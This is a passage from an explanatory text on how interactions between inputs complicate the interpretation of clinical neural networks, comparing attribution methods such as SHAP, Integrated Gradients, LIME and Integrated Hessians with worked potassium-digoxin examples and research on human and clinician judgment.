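Instead of going through the regions, a reader could try to list which inputs interact and how. A model with 59 inputs has 59 main effects, 1,711 pairs and 32,509 triples. If the reader spent one minute on each, the pairs would take more than 28 hours and the triples another 542, or over 13 working weeks. The inputs can form 2^59 groups of all sizes, which is nearly 600 million billion.

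One minute per pair is also optimistic. For two continuous inputs, the reader would need a chart showing the score for every combination of their values. That chart might change with a third input, so someone would have to decide what values to hold the other 57 inputs at.

It might seem quicker to inspect the hidden units, since COMPOSER has only 65 of them. The trouble is that one unit can take part in several patterns. Suppose a network has two more inputs, fever (x3) and a fast heart rate (x4), both running from 0 to 1, and these two units:

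h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 1)

g = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

Suppose also that the final sum contains 2·h − 2·g. For a patient with severely low potassium and either the full dose of digoxin or a high fever, h is 1 and g is 0, so the two units add 2 to the log-odds. For a patient with a high fever and a very fast heart rate, h and g are both 1, so they add nothing. A reader who saw only that h was 1, with a weight of 2, could not tell which combination of findings had switched it on, or whether that combination had raised the risk. In a deep network, g might be several layers away from h.

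A single interaction can also be spread over many units. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, argue that interactions belong to the network as a whole and not to particular units. They contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which studies what individual units and small circuits do. Chu and colleagues also doubt that studying units one at a time explains much about how the entire network behaves, though they accept that it gives useful insight into each unit.

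### Do networks use only a few interactions?

A network could contain all 32,509 triples, but a trained network may use very few of them. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who take one input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, and select nine or ten parts of it, such as patches or words. They then run the network on the input with every possible combination of these parts masked, which makes 1,024 versions for ten parts.

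Next, they look for simple rules that reproduce all of these outputs. An AND rule adds a fixed amount to the score if every part in a certain group is visible, and an OR rule does so if at least one is. With ten parts, there are 2,048 possible rules. The average number of rules with a noticeable effect ranged from 10 to 79 across image classifiers, language models and a network that recognizes three-dimensional shapes. The 100 strongest rules accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the outputs.

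Earlier research found similar numbers. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reports about 20 to 80 strong interactions per input, counting an interaction as strong if its effect is more than 5 percent of the largest effect. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) uses the same threshold. A lower threshold would give a longer list, but the close match that Zhang and colleagues obtained with 100 rules shows that the interactions they left out had little combined effect on the outputs.

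They also argue mathematically that strong interactions must be few if the network's average confidence rises as more parts become visible, and if it rises smoothly. Both conditions held for most of the inputs they tested. A clinical risk score may not meet the first condition, because revealing a laboratory result can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the result is abnormal.

For the arrhythmia network, such a list is short enough for anyone to read. If masking an input means setting it to zero, the list for the patient with severely low potassium and the full dose contains a starting value of −3, an effect of 0.5 for potassium, 0.5 for digoxin and 2 for the two together. These four numbers reproduce the score for the patient and for every masked version.

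However, the list differs for other patients. When both inputs are 0.7, the starting value is still −3, but the separate effects are 0.35 each and the joint effect is 0.8. When both are 0.4, the joint effect is zero. A clinician who learned from the first patient that low potassium and digoxin together add 2 to the log-odds would be wrong about the other two. Each list is exact for one patient and for versions of that patient with inputs masked, but it doesn't cover intermediate values, such as a half-corrected potassium level.

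A reader could still save effort if the same groups of inputs kept appearing. Zhang and colleagues found that the 100 most frequent strong interactions across photographs of people wearing glasses covered 83 percent of the strong interactions in an individual photograph. For three-dimensional models of motorbikes, the figure was 69 percent. Interactions among many parts were less dependable. The researchers trained a second network directly on the test data and checked which interactions reappeared in it. More than 70 percent of the effects of single parts reappeared, but only about a third of the effects of groups of six. A clinician could reasonably give less weight to a complicated interaction than to a simple one.

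Most hospital models have far more than ten inputs, and with 59 inputs no computer could run every masked version. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that handles about 1,000 inputs. It chooses the masks so that each strong interaction leaves a recognizable pattern in the outputs, then decodes these patterns with an algorithm from error-correcting codes, which are used to recover messages sent over noisy channels. In one example, a language model rates the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." SPEX finds that "never" and "fails" have a joint effect, as one would expect from a double negative. Most of the interactions it finds involve fewer than five inputs. The method relies on strong interactions being rare, so it may miss much of what a network does if they are common.

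SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs to explain one output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reduces this to a tenth by using the fact that when a large group of inputs interacts in a language model, smaller groups within it usually do too. A human reader could use the same shortcut and examine pairs before triples. This shortcut would fail for a pattern like XOR, in which neither input alone has any effect on average but the pair has a large one.

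If clinical networks behave in the same way, a person would have to read only a few dozen actual interactions instead of tens of thousands of possible ones. An engineer auditing a model could do this for each of several typical patients, but a nurse who has just received a sepsis alert could not. Researchers tested these methods on text, images and shapes, so the results might be different for patient records.

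### How many interacting variables can people follow?

Even a short list is of little use if nobody can understand its entries. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how complex an interaction can be before people can't follow it. They gave 30 academics bar graphs of interactions among two to five variables, along with incomplete sentences describing the graphs. The participants had to complete the sentences and then rate their confidence.

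Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues conclude that a person can process at most about four variables at once.

The difficulty rises quickly because each new variable doubles the number of predictions to compare. To see whether potassium and digoxin interact, a reader compares four predictions, as in the double difference. To see whether low magnesium changes that interaction, the reader compares the double difference at normal magnesium with the one at low magnesium, which takes eight predictions. Adding kidney function makes sixteen, and adding age makes thirty-two.

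The participants were used to interpreting this type of data, so people with less practice would probably not have done better. But the variables were fictitious, which made the task harder than most clinical problems. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news summary of the study, explains that people normally combine familiar items into a single "chunk," and that the researchers wanted to prevent this. A kidney specialist who sees high creatinine, high urea and high potassium may think of them as one thing, kidney failure. Clinicians may therefore be able to follow interactions among more than four measurements if the measurements form familiar groups. However, the combinations in a neural network's hidden units may not match the groups that doctors learn.

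The study also tested only what people can hold in their heads, so a person with a computer, enough time and well-designed charts might still be able to check a five-way interaction step by step. Its findings are more relevant to a nurse or doctor who has a minute to decide whether an alert makes sense. Halford warned in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that overloaded workers may simplify the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure or in unusual circumstances. A clinician who assumes that potassium always has the same effect on the model's score would be simplifying in this way.

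### Do clinicians themselves think in interactions?

Clinicians combine many findings and often say that the meaning of one depends on the others. If they do reason this way, a network full of interactions might not be so foreign to them. In the 1960s, psychologists began fitting equations to experts' judgments to test whether they reason this way.

*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) describes one such study, by Slovic, Paul Hoffman and Leonard Rorer. Radiologists used signs visible in X-rays to judge how likely stomach ulcers were to be malignant. The researchers separated each radiologist's judgments into main effects and interactions. They often found interactions, but these had only a slight influence overall. A linear combination of the signs predicted most of the variation in the diagnoses.

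Slovic objected to the conclusion that doctors are basically additive models and that a hospital would lose little of their judgment by replacing them with a list of weights. He based his objection partly on a second study, in which he asked two stockbrokers to rate hypothetical companies described by 11 factors, each with two possible values. All combinations would have required 2,048 companies, so he used 128 and assumed that complicated interactions were negligible. Main effects explained 72 percent of the variance in one broker's ratings and interactions only 7 percent. For the other broker, the figures were 80 and 5 percent.

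These shares of variance look small partly because they are based on squared effects, which gives larger effects more weight. When Slovic compared the sizes of the effects without squaring them, interactions accounted for 27 percent of the total for the first broker and 19 percent for the second. He also argued that when two factors interact, their main effects could be counted as part of the interaction, since neither factor has a fixed meaning. Counting them this way raised the interactions' share of variance to 36 percent for the first broker and 85 percent for the second.

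An additive equation fitted to a hospital's network may explain most of the variation in the predictions and still be far off for the patients in whom the interactions are strongest. In the arrhythmia network, main effects explain 82 percent of the variance in the log-odds and the interaction explains 18 percent, if the four patients in the table are equally common. Yet low potassium adds five times as much to the log-odds for a patient on the full dose of digoxin as for one who takes none. The best additive equation would give the patient with both risk factors a probability of 38 percent, while the network gives 50 percent.

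Studies of clinical psychologists support Slovic's objection. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, reanalyzed data from the 1950s in which 29 clinicians had used scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Of these clinicians, 25 gave a score more weight when it indicated more disturbance than the patient's other scores. Adding this pattern to the linear equation raised the share of variance explained by only about one percentage point on average, from around 58%, so the usual statistic barely reflected a pattern that nearly all the clinicians followed. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* also finds that non-linear models fit these clinicians' judgments better than a linear one.

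Using interactions did not make the clinicians more accurate. The experienced psychologists used them more than the trainees did, but the two groups' judgments had almost the same correlation with the hospital's diagnosis (0.285 for the psychologists and 0.281 for the trainees). Ganzach also considers that the clinicians' response to each score may have been curved, which would be non-linear but additive. He prefers the interaction explanation because it is simpler, although the two are hard to separate in such data, just as a network may learn one of x1·x2 and x1² in place of the other.

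Equations of this kind also start from the signs on an X-ray, although a radiologist first has to decide whether each sign is there. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave radiologists difficult chest films of children, together with invented medical histories. The same films appeared with histories that suggested bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, and with histories that suggested a healthy child. The histories changed both the radiologists' estimates of whether the child was ill and the signs they reported seeing. Part of the interaction between history and film therefore takes place before anyone fits an equation to the reported signs.

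None of these experiments asked anyone to check a model, so they offer only indirect evidence about how well clinicians could do it. A linear equation that predicts a radiologist's diagnoses does not show that the radiologist reasons linearly, much less that the radiologist couldn't recognize an interaction. Slovic showed one of the brokers three graphs, each of an interaction in the broker's own ratings, and asked the broker to explain them. Among companies with falling profit margins, the broker had preferred those that paid high dividends, and among companies with rising margins, those that paid low dividends. The broker explained that a growing company should reinvest its profits, while a high dividend compensates investors for poor prospects. The broker gave similar explanations for the other two graphs.

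People can apparently understand an interaction between two familiar variables when they see it on its own. Clinicians know many such pairs. Norman and colleagues mention creatinine, which depends on body mass, protein intake and pregnancy as well as on the kidneys, so the same value may be normal in one patient and seriously abnormal in another. A clinician could look at a chart of how a network's score changes with creatinine in pregnant and non-pregnant patients and judge whether the difference is plausible. This is much easier than tracing the network, but it would reveal problems only in the pairs that someone had thought to plot.

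## What do explanation scores leave out when inputs interact?

A nurse who opens a COMPOSER alert sees a list of single inputs. Lists like this usually rest on attributions, which are scores that assign each input a share of one prediction. The list has no separate entry for an effect that two inputs produce jointly, so an attribution method has to assign that effect to individual inputs, and the common methods do this differently.

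### How the methods score one prediction

In the arrhythmia network, a patient with severely low potassium and a full dose of digoxin has log-odds of 0. A patient with normal potassium and no digoxin has log-odds of −3 and can serve as the baseline, the reference point for the explanation. The explanation has to divide the difference of 3 between potassium and digoxin.

SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players that comes from game theory. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) describe the procedure in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. It starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the patient's own values one at a time, and credits each input with the change in the score when that input is switched. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

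Two inputs can be added in only two orders. If potassium is added first, the log-odds rise from −3 to −2.5, so potassium gets 0.5. If it is added after digoxin, they rise from −2.5 to 0, so it gets 2.5. The average is 1.5, and digoxin also gets 1.5. With 59 inputs, an exact calculation could require running the model on 2^59 combinations, so software estimates the average from a sample of them.

Integrated Gradients changes all the inputs together instead of one at a time. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the patient x and averages the slope for each input along the way:

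score for input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the arrhythmia network, the unit h3 is off for the first half of this line and on for the second half. The slope for potassium is therefore 0.5 in the first half and 2.5 in the second, which again averages 1.5.

A simpler method multiplies the slope at the patient by the value of the input. The slope at this patient is 2.5 for both potassium and digoxin, so each gets a score of 2.5. The scores add up to 5, although the difference to explain is only 3. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) describes Integrated Gradients as closely related to this method, but with an average slope in place of the single slope.

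LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's data, runs them through the network and fits a linear regression to the results, usually counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The regression weights are the explanation. If the alterations are small, h3 stays on and LIME gives potassium a weight of 2.5. If the copies are instead the four patients in the earlier table, counted equally, the weight is 1.5. The user has to choose how much to alter the data, and the explanation depends on that choice.

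One can also add a single input to the baseline and leave the others normal. For potassium, this gives 0.5. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses this calculation in a method called Archipelago, but applies it to whole groups of interacting inputs.

| Method | Potassium's score in the network | Potassium's score in the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 |
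| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slope times input | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME, small alterations | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME, four patients weighted equally | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Potassium added alone to the baseline | 0.5 | 1.5 |

All of these numbers are correct. Potassium adds 0.5 without digoxin and 2.5 with it, and each number is one of these effects or an average of them. In the additive model, potassium has only one effect, so every method gives the same number.

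### The same chart for two different models

SHAP gives potassium and digoxin a score of 1.5 each in both models. Both models also predict a risk of 50 percent for this patient and 4.7 percent for the baseline patient, so a clinician would see identical charts.

The models behave differently when someone enters a normal potassium value. The risk falls to 18.2 percent in the additive model but to 7.6 percent in the network, where the joint effect disappears along with potassium's own effect. A clinician who subtracted potassium's 1.5 from the score would expect 18.2 percent in both cases, which is more than twice what the network predicts.

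Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't distinguish the two models. Adding potassium first raises the network's predicted risk by 2.8 percentage points, and adding it second raises it by 42.4. In the additive model, the figures are 13.5 and 31.8. Both pairs average 22.6 points, so the charts are still the same.

SHAP often uses the average over a set of patients as its baseline, rather than one healthy patient. If the four patients in the table are equally common, the network's average log-odds are −2, and potassium and digoxin each score 1. The additive model −4 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 has the same average, and it gives this patient the same prediction and scores. But in the additive model, correcting potassium lowers the risk only to 11.9 percent. Changing the baseline changes which additive model produces the same chart as the network, but there is still one that does.

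Scores can also hide an input's influence completely. In the XOR network, the output is 0 when both inputs are 1. Whichever input changes from 0 to 1 first raises the output by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1, so each input's Shapley value, averaged over both orders, is zero. Yet changing either input back to 0 would raise the output to 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on survival. That inference is unsound because an input can affect the output even when its Shapley value is zero, as in the XOR network.

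Comparing explanation scores across patients can reveal an interaction that one patient's chart doesn't show. With the healthy patient as the baseline, severely low potassium gets a Shapley value of 1.5 in the patient on digoxin but 0.5 in a patient who doesn't take it. In an additive model, the same potassium value would get the same score in everyone. An engineer with charts for thousands of patients could therefore notice that something modifies potassium's effect and look for what it is, but a nurse with one alert can't make that comparison.

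### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of them, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to list the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs, but not to give matching numbers, since the methods use different units.

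Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. One test used a neural network that predicted from seven inputs whether a criminal defendant would be rated as likely to reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for several defendants. The disagreement was stronger on credit data with 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is an input. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their 11 top-ranked words in the same position.

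For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP scored patches and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over slightly altered copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Not all of this disagreement comes from interactions. A slope measures the effect of one more unit of an input, while a Shapley value measures how much the patient's actual value contributed. In a regression that gives potassium a weight of 1.5, the slope is 1.5 for everyone, but the contribution is 0.15 for a patient whose potassium input is 0.1. The two methods can therefore rank inputs differently even though this model has no interactions. In the tests on defendants, the plain slope and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, as did Integrated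 Gradients and slope times input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, as one would expect if the two pairs measure different things.

Interactions and non-linearity probably account for some of the remaining disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for the neural network compared with logistic regression, and suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity. They didn't test patient data, so it is uncertain how much the methods would disagree about a sepsis alert.

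Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 percent of the answers about how they resolve such conflicts, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do. When SHAP was one of the two options, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. If specialists have no good way to choose, a hospital that buys a model with one explanation method built in probably had no good reason for choosing that method either.

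### What a score cannot guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't be relied on to show how a model behaves near a given patient. They ask whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction, and whether changing it would make any difference at all. Disagreement between methods would matter less if one of them could reliably answer such questions.

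Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if an input's score in an additive model depends only on that input's own part of the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often cite these properties as reasons to trust the scores.

The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the input can take a range of values around the patient's own, and the baseline includes values outside that range. Second, the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behavior near the patient with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

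Under these assumptions, for any behavior near the patient and any score, there is a model that has both. Completeness ties the score to the difference between the model's predictions for the patient and the baseline. Changing the model's behavior far from the patient can change that difference, and so the score, without changing its behavior nearby. Two networks can therefore have the same score for potassium even though raising potassium raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other.

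A clinician who sees only the score can't tell these networks apart. If a rule for reading scores correctly answers "rising" for one network 80 percent of the time, it also answers "rising" 80 percent of the time for the other, where it is wrong. In the language of diagnostic tests, for any such rule:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. Both quantities refer to the worst case among the possible models, so the theorem means that the score alone can't guarantee anything better than guessing. It doesn't rule out that some scores are useful.

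Explanation scores can fail this way even without interactions. Suppose an additive model of surgical risk contains a U-shaped curve for blood pressure. A patient with very low pressure and a patient with very high pressure may both get a score of +1, although raising the pressure would lower the first patient's predicted risk and increase the second's. A doctor could guess the direction from the pressure reading and medical training, but not from the score. The doctor could also look at the additive model's curve, but a network with interactions has no single curve to look at.

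Explanation scores might be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables, on subjects such as wine, credit and proteins, and three collections of images. They found the right answers by running each network on 20 slightly changed versions of an example. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on images. None of the datasets contained patient records, and the questions were about small changes, which suit methods that look only at inputs close to the example.

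The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behavior these methods all recover exactly, or to questions about tiny changes, which the model's slope at the patient's values can answer. For larger changes, one can run the model again with different values. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many runs it takes to discover that a model responds to an input, if there is a known limit on how steeply its output can change. In their example, the output moves by more than 1 percent when ten inputs change by up to 5 percent, and about 20,000 random trials would detect this over 90 percent of the time. For a single input under the same conditions, the formula gives a 92 percent chance of detection after five trials.

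For the arrhythmia models, a single run with a normal potassium value is enough to distinguish the network from the additive model, which the SHAP chart cannot do.

### What the scores are good for

One reply to these criticisms is that a Shapley value is meant to divide a total among the inputs, not to predict what happens when an input changes, so it is a mistake to read a share as an effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues list four rules that a fair division should follow: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each model. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four. Potassium and digoxin are interchangeable in the arrhythmia network, so any fair division must give them 1.5 each.

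An input that makes no difference to the model gets an exact Shapley value of zero, so a nonzero value means that the model uses that input somewhere. A developer who found a large score for the priest's visit in the intensive-care model would know that something was wrong. But as XOR shows, the model may still use an input whose score is zero. Detecting the inputs a model uses also depends on the version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues point to earlier findings that one version, which replaces missing inputs with values typical for similar patients, can give large scores to inputs that the model ignores.

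Other researchers defend the scores as one tool among several. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes no position on whether explanations make models transparent, and treats explanations as signals to use alongside debugging, validation and verification. It proposes a way of training networks that controls how much the explanation methods disagree. This might spare developers some confusion, but methods can agree and still give incomplete explanations. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on the arrhythmia network, and both leave out the interaction.

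Some critics accept part of this defense. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that explaining black boxes after the fact has failed to earn users' trust and that experts should verify a system's outputs instead, but they still consider explanation tools useful for debugging. Both sides would therefore let an engineer use SHAP to look for faults. They disagree mainly about whether to show the SHAP chart to the person who has to act on the prediction.

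### Methods that score pairs

If the trouble is that a chart has no entry for joint effects, the obvious remedy is to add one. Several methods do this.

One is the H-statistic, from Friedman and Popescu, whose definition of an interaction appeared earlier. It measures how much of the joint effect of two inputs remains after subtracting their separate effects:

H² = Σ [F₁₂(x1, x2) − F₁(x1) − F₂(x2)]² / Σ F₁₂(x1, x2)²

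F₁₂ is the model's average score when both inputs are fixed at given values and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. F₁ and F₂ are the corresponding averages with only one input fixed. All three are shifted to have a mean of zero, and the sums are over the patients. For the four arrhythmia patients, H² is 1/5.5, or 0.18, which matches the share of variance due to the interaction in the previous section. For XOR, H² is 1 because the inputs have no separate effects.

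H² describes a whole population, so it doesn't show which patients the interaction affects. It can also miss interactions that depend on a third input. If digoxin strengthened potassium's effect in half of the patients and weakened it equally in the rest, depending on their magnesium levels, the opposite effects would cancel out in the average.

Neural Interaction Detection, from the survey by Tsang and colleagues, detects interactions from the weights of shared hidden units instead of the predictions. For each unit in the first layer, it takes the smaller of the two inputs' weights and multiplies it by the unit's influence on the output. In the arrhythmia network, only h3 receives both inputs, so the pair's score is 1 × 2 = 2. The method is fast because it doesn't test the pairs one by one.

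However, the result depends on how the network is built. Since neither input is ever negative, one could replace h1 and h2 with a single unit, ReLU(x1 + x2), and give it a weight of 0.5. Every patient would get the same prediction, but the pair's score would rise to 2.5. Janizek and colleagues object to this dependence and add that the method works only for plain feed-forward networks, not for transformers or the networks usually used to analyze images.

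The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value to pairs. It is the average of the double difference for two inputs, computed with different sets of the other inputs switched to the patient's values. The arrhythmia network has no other inputs, so the index is the double difference, 2. The separate effects of potassium and digoxin are then 0.5 each, and the three numbers add up to 3. A chart showing all three would distinguish the network from the additive model, where the pair's index would be zero.

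The index becomes harder to read when three inputs interact. Suppose each of three findings adds 1 to a score by itself, and all three together add another 12. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the index inflates such effects. In this example, it gives each pair 6, for a total of 18, although the interaction adds only 12. Subtracting each finding's share of the pair scores from its Shapley value leaves a separate effect of −1, even though each finding alone raises the score.

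A rule that is positive when at least two of three signs are present causes a different problem. For any two signs, the double difference is 1 when the third is absent, because both are then needed, and −1 when the third is present, because either is then enough. The index averages these to zero for every pair, as if no two signs interacted, even though the rule consists entirely of interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues propose an alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, which gives each pair a third of the total in this case. In the example with the bonus of 12, it gives each pair 4 and each finding its own 1.

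### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues start from Integrated Gradients. The score it gives to potassium is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to that score, and ask how much of it comes from digoxin. For two different inputs i and j, this gives:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The term Γᵢᵢ is what remains of input i's score after subtracting its terms with all the other inputs. All the terms add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

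For ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues first replace ReLU with SoftPlus, which doesn't require retraining. A larger β makes the bends in SoftPlus sharper and the integral harder to estimate. For a network with one layer, their upper limit on the number of points needed to estimate the integral grows with the square of β. In practice, their problems needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50.

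In a test on a network trained to compute XOR, Integrated Gradients gave both inputs a score of zero whether both were on or both were off. Integrated Hessians also gave zeros when both were off, but when both were on, it gave each input 5.48 for its own effect and −5.48 for its interaction with the other. The Integrated Gradients scores left out the fact that each input raises the output and the combination cancels the increase.

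They also tested Integrated Hessians on artificial data, where the outcome was a sum of 20 interactions among ten inputs. It found the strongest interactions sooner than the quick methods they compared it with, and did about as well as the indices based on Shapley values.

### An interaction of 2, or of 0.69?

Methods that report interactions give different sizes for the same interaction. A simple example is the product x1·x2 when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. Changing either input alone from the baseline leaves the product at 0, so the Shapley interaction index assigns the full value of 1 to the pair. Integrated Hessians assigns 1/4 to x1 with itself, 1/4 to x2 with itself, and 1/4 to the pair in each direction, so half of a pure interaction appears to belong to the inputs separately.

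The same thing happens in the arrhythmia network. The Integrated Hessians values below are the limits as β grows and SoftPlus approaches ReLU.

| Method | Potassium by itself | Digoxin by itself | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | not reported |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Archipelago | not reported | not reported | 3 |

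Every row adds up to 3, apart from rounding in the Integrated Hessians row. The Shapley interaction index compares only the four corner patients, so its 0.5 is the amount low potassium adds without digoxin. Integrated Hessians follows the straight line on which potassium and digoxin rise together, and a clinician can't translate its 1.15 into the effect of any particular change. The corner values are easier to use for someone who wants to know how digoxin changes the effect of potassium.

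Archipelago gives the pair a single score because Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu don't consider a double difference an explanation. They use it only to detect which inputs interact, and then report how much the whole group adds to the baseline. Their example is the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie," which Janizek and colleagues had analyzed. Its negative words interact positively because each extra one adds less negativity than it would alone. Janizek and colleagues regard this as a real feature of language, but Tsang and colleagues reply that a reader expects "bad" and "awful" to make a review more negative, not less.

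The same confusion could arise with kidney tests. Suppose high creatinine and high urea each add 1 to a risk score, but together add only 1.5 because they partly measure the same thing. The double difference is −0.5. A doctor who saw "creatinine and urea together: −0.5" might think the combination was protective, even though it raises the patient's risk score by 1.5. Anyone designing a display of interactions would have to explain that a negative number here means overlap.

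### Interactions in medical data

The most detailed medical example comes from Janizek and colleagues, who used data on acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Each of the 12,362 samples recorded how one patient's cancer cells responded to a pair of drugs in a test. The network's 1,235 inputs described the drugs and the cells.

According to Integrated Gradients, the most important input was whether the drug pair included venetoclax. Its presence generally predicted a better response, but the size of its score varied from sample to sample. As with potassium, this variation suggested that other inputs modified the effect. Integrated Hessians traced some of the variation to the other drug in the pair. The network had learned that venetoclax and artemisinin together do less than one would expect from their separate effects, and outside data showed the same pattern. The shortfall was larger in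 samples where a group of cancer-related genes was more active.

A list of important inputs would have ranked venetoclax first without showing which drug to avoid combining it with. But the interaction values were a few thousandths, far smaller than venetoclax's own scores, so artemisinin explains only a small part of the variation. The researchers also checked only one interaction out of more than 760,000 possible pairs, which is little evidence of how reliable the others are. The tests were done on cells and did not measure patient survival.

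Shao, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to health records. Their paper, *Enhancing Clinical Data Analysis by Explaining Interaction Effects between Covariates*, addresses interactions in deep networks as part of work on the risk of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias.

In some health data, interactions seem to be weak. *Machine learning-based health environmental-clinical risk scores in European children* used SHAP to compare the ten largest separate effects with the ten largest pairwise interactions in models of mental and cardiometabolic health. On average, the separate effects were 7.4 to 8.8 times as large as the interactions. For mental health, the strongest interaction was between the mother's stress and the child's allergic rhinitis.

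Such averages can hide an interaction that matters greatly to a few patients. Suppose 10 percent of patients have severely low potassium and 5 percent take a full dose of digoxin, independently of each other. In the arrhythmia network, the interaction's average size over all patients is only about a third of potassium's average separate effect, because hardly any patients have both. For patients on digoxin, low potassium adds five times as much to the log-odds as it does for everyone else. *Modeling nonlinear and interaction effects of spatiotemporal and nongenetic factors improves prediction* also has to average individual people's scores to find out which interactions matter across a population. This kind of average can guide research, but a clinician needs the score for the individual patient.

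### Costs and false discoveries

Exact Shapley interactions take too long to compute for most networks, because the number of input combinations doubles with each added input. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on a network with five layers of 128 units, explaining 1,000 samples each time. With 500 inputs, even a rough estimate of the Shapley interaction index would have taken about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was much faster at that size, because graphics processors can compute the second derivatives it uses in parallel.

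Archipelago saves time by testing each pair in only two settings, with all the other inputs either at the patient's values or at the baseline. For 59 inputs, this takes about 3,500 model runs, which a computer can easily manage. But the method assumes that no important interaction requires a mixture of the patient's values and baseline values. The rule about two signs out of three shows how much such mixtures can matter.

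Testing many pairs of inputs also produces false alarms. With 59 inputs there are 1,711 pairs, and a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of the pairs that don't interact could report more than 80 false interactions. Most of the methods above rank the pairs without providing an error rate, so the user has to choose a cutoff.

In *DeepROCK*, Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) tried to control the share of false discoveries by generating a fake input, called a knockoff, for each real one. A knockoff is correlated with the other inputs in the same way as the real input, but has no further connection to the outcome. They trained a network on the real inputs and knockoffs together. Any interaction involving a knockoff must be false, so the number of these near the top of the ranking indicates how many of the real pairs there are also false.

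In tests on ten artificial datasets with 30 inputs, of which only ten mattered, the target was no more than 20 percent false discoveries. The method missed this target with the usual interaction scores, including one based on Integrated Hessians, probably because two inputs with strong separate effects tend to get a high interaction score even if they don't interact. Dividing each pair's score by a measure of the two inputs' separate importance brought false discoveries well below 20 percent. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) extends the approach to other kinds of models and also removes the separate effects before ranking the pairs.

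Chen and colleagues then analyzed 79 measurements from 14,407 Americans examined in the early 1970s, of whom 4,785 died before 1992. This time they aimed to keep false discoveries to at most 10 percent. One version of the method found 7 interactions and another found 12. The researchers found support in the medical literature for 6 of the 7 and 10 of the 12.

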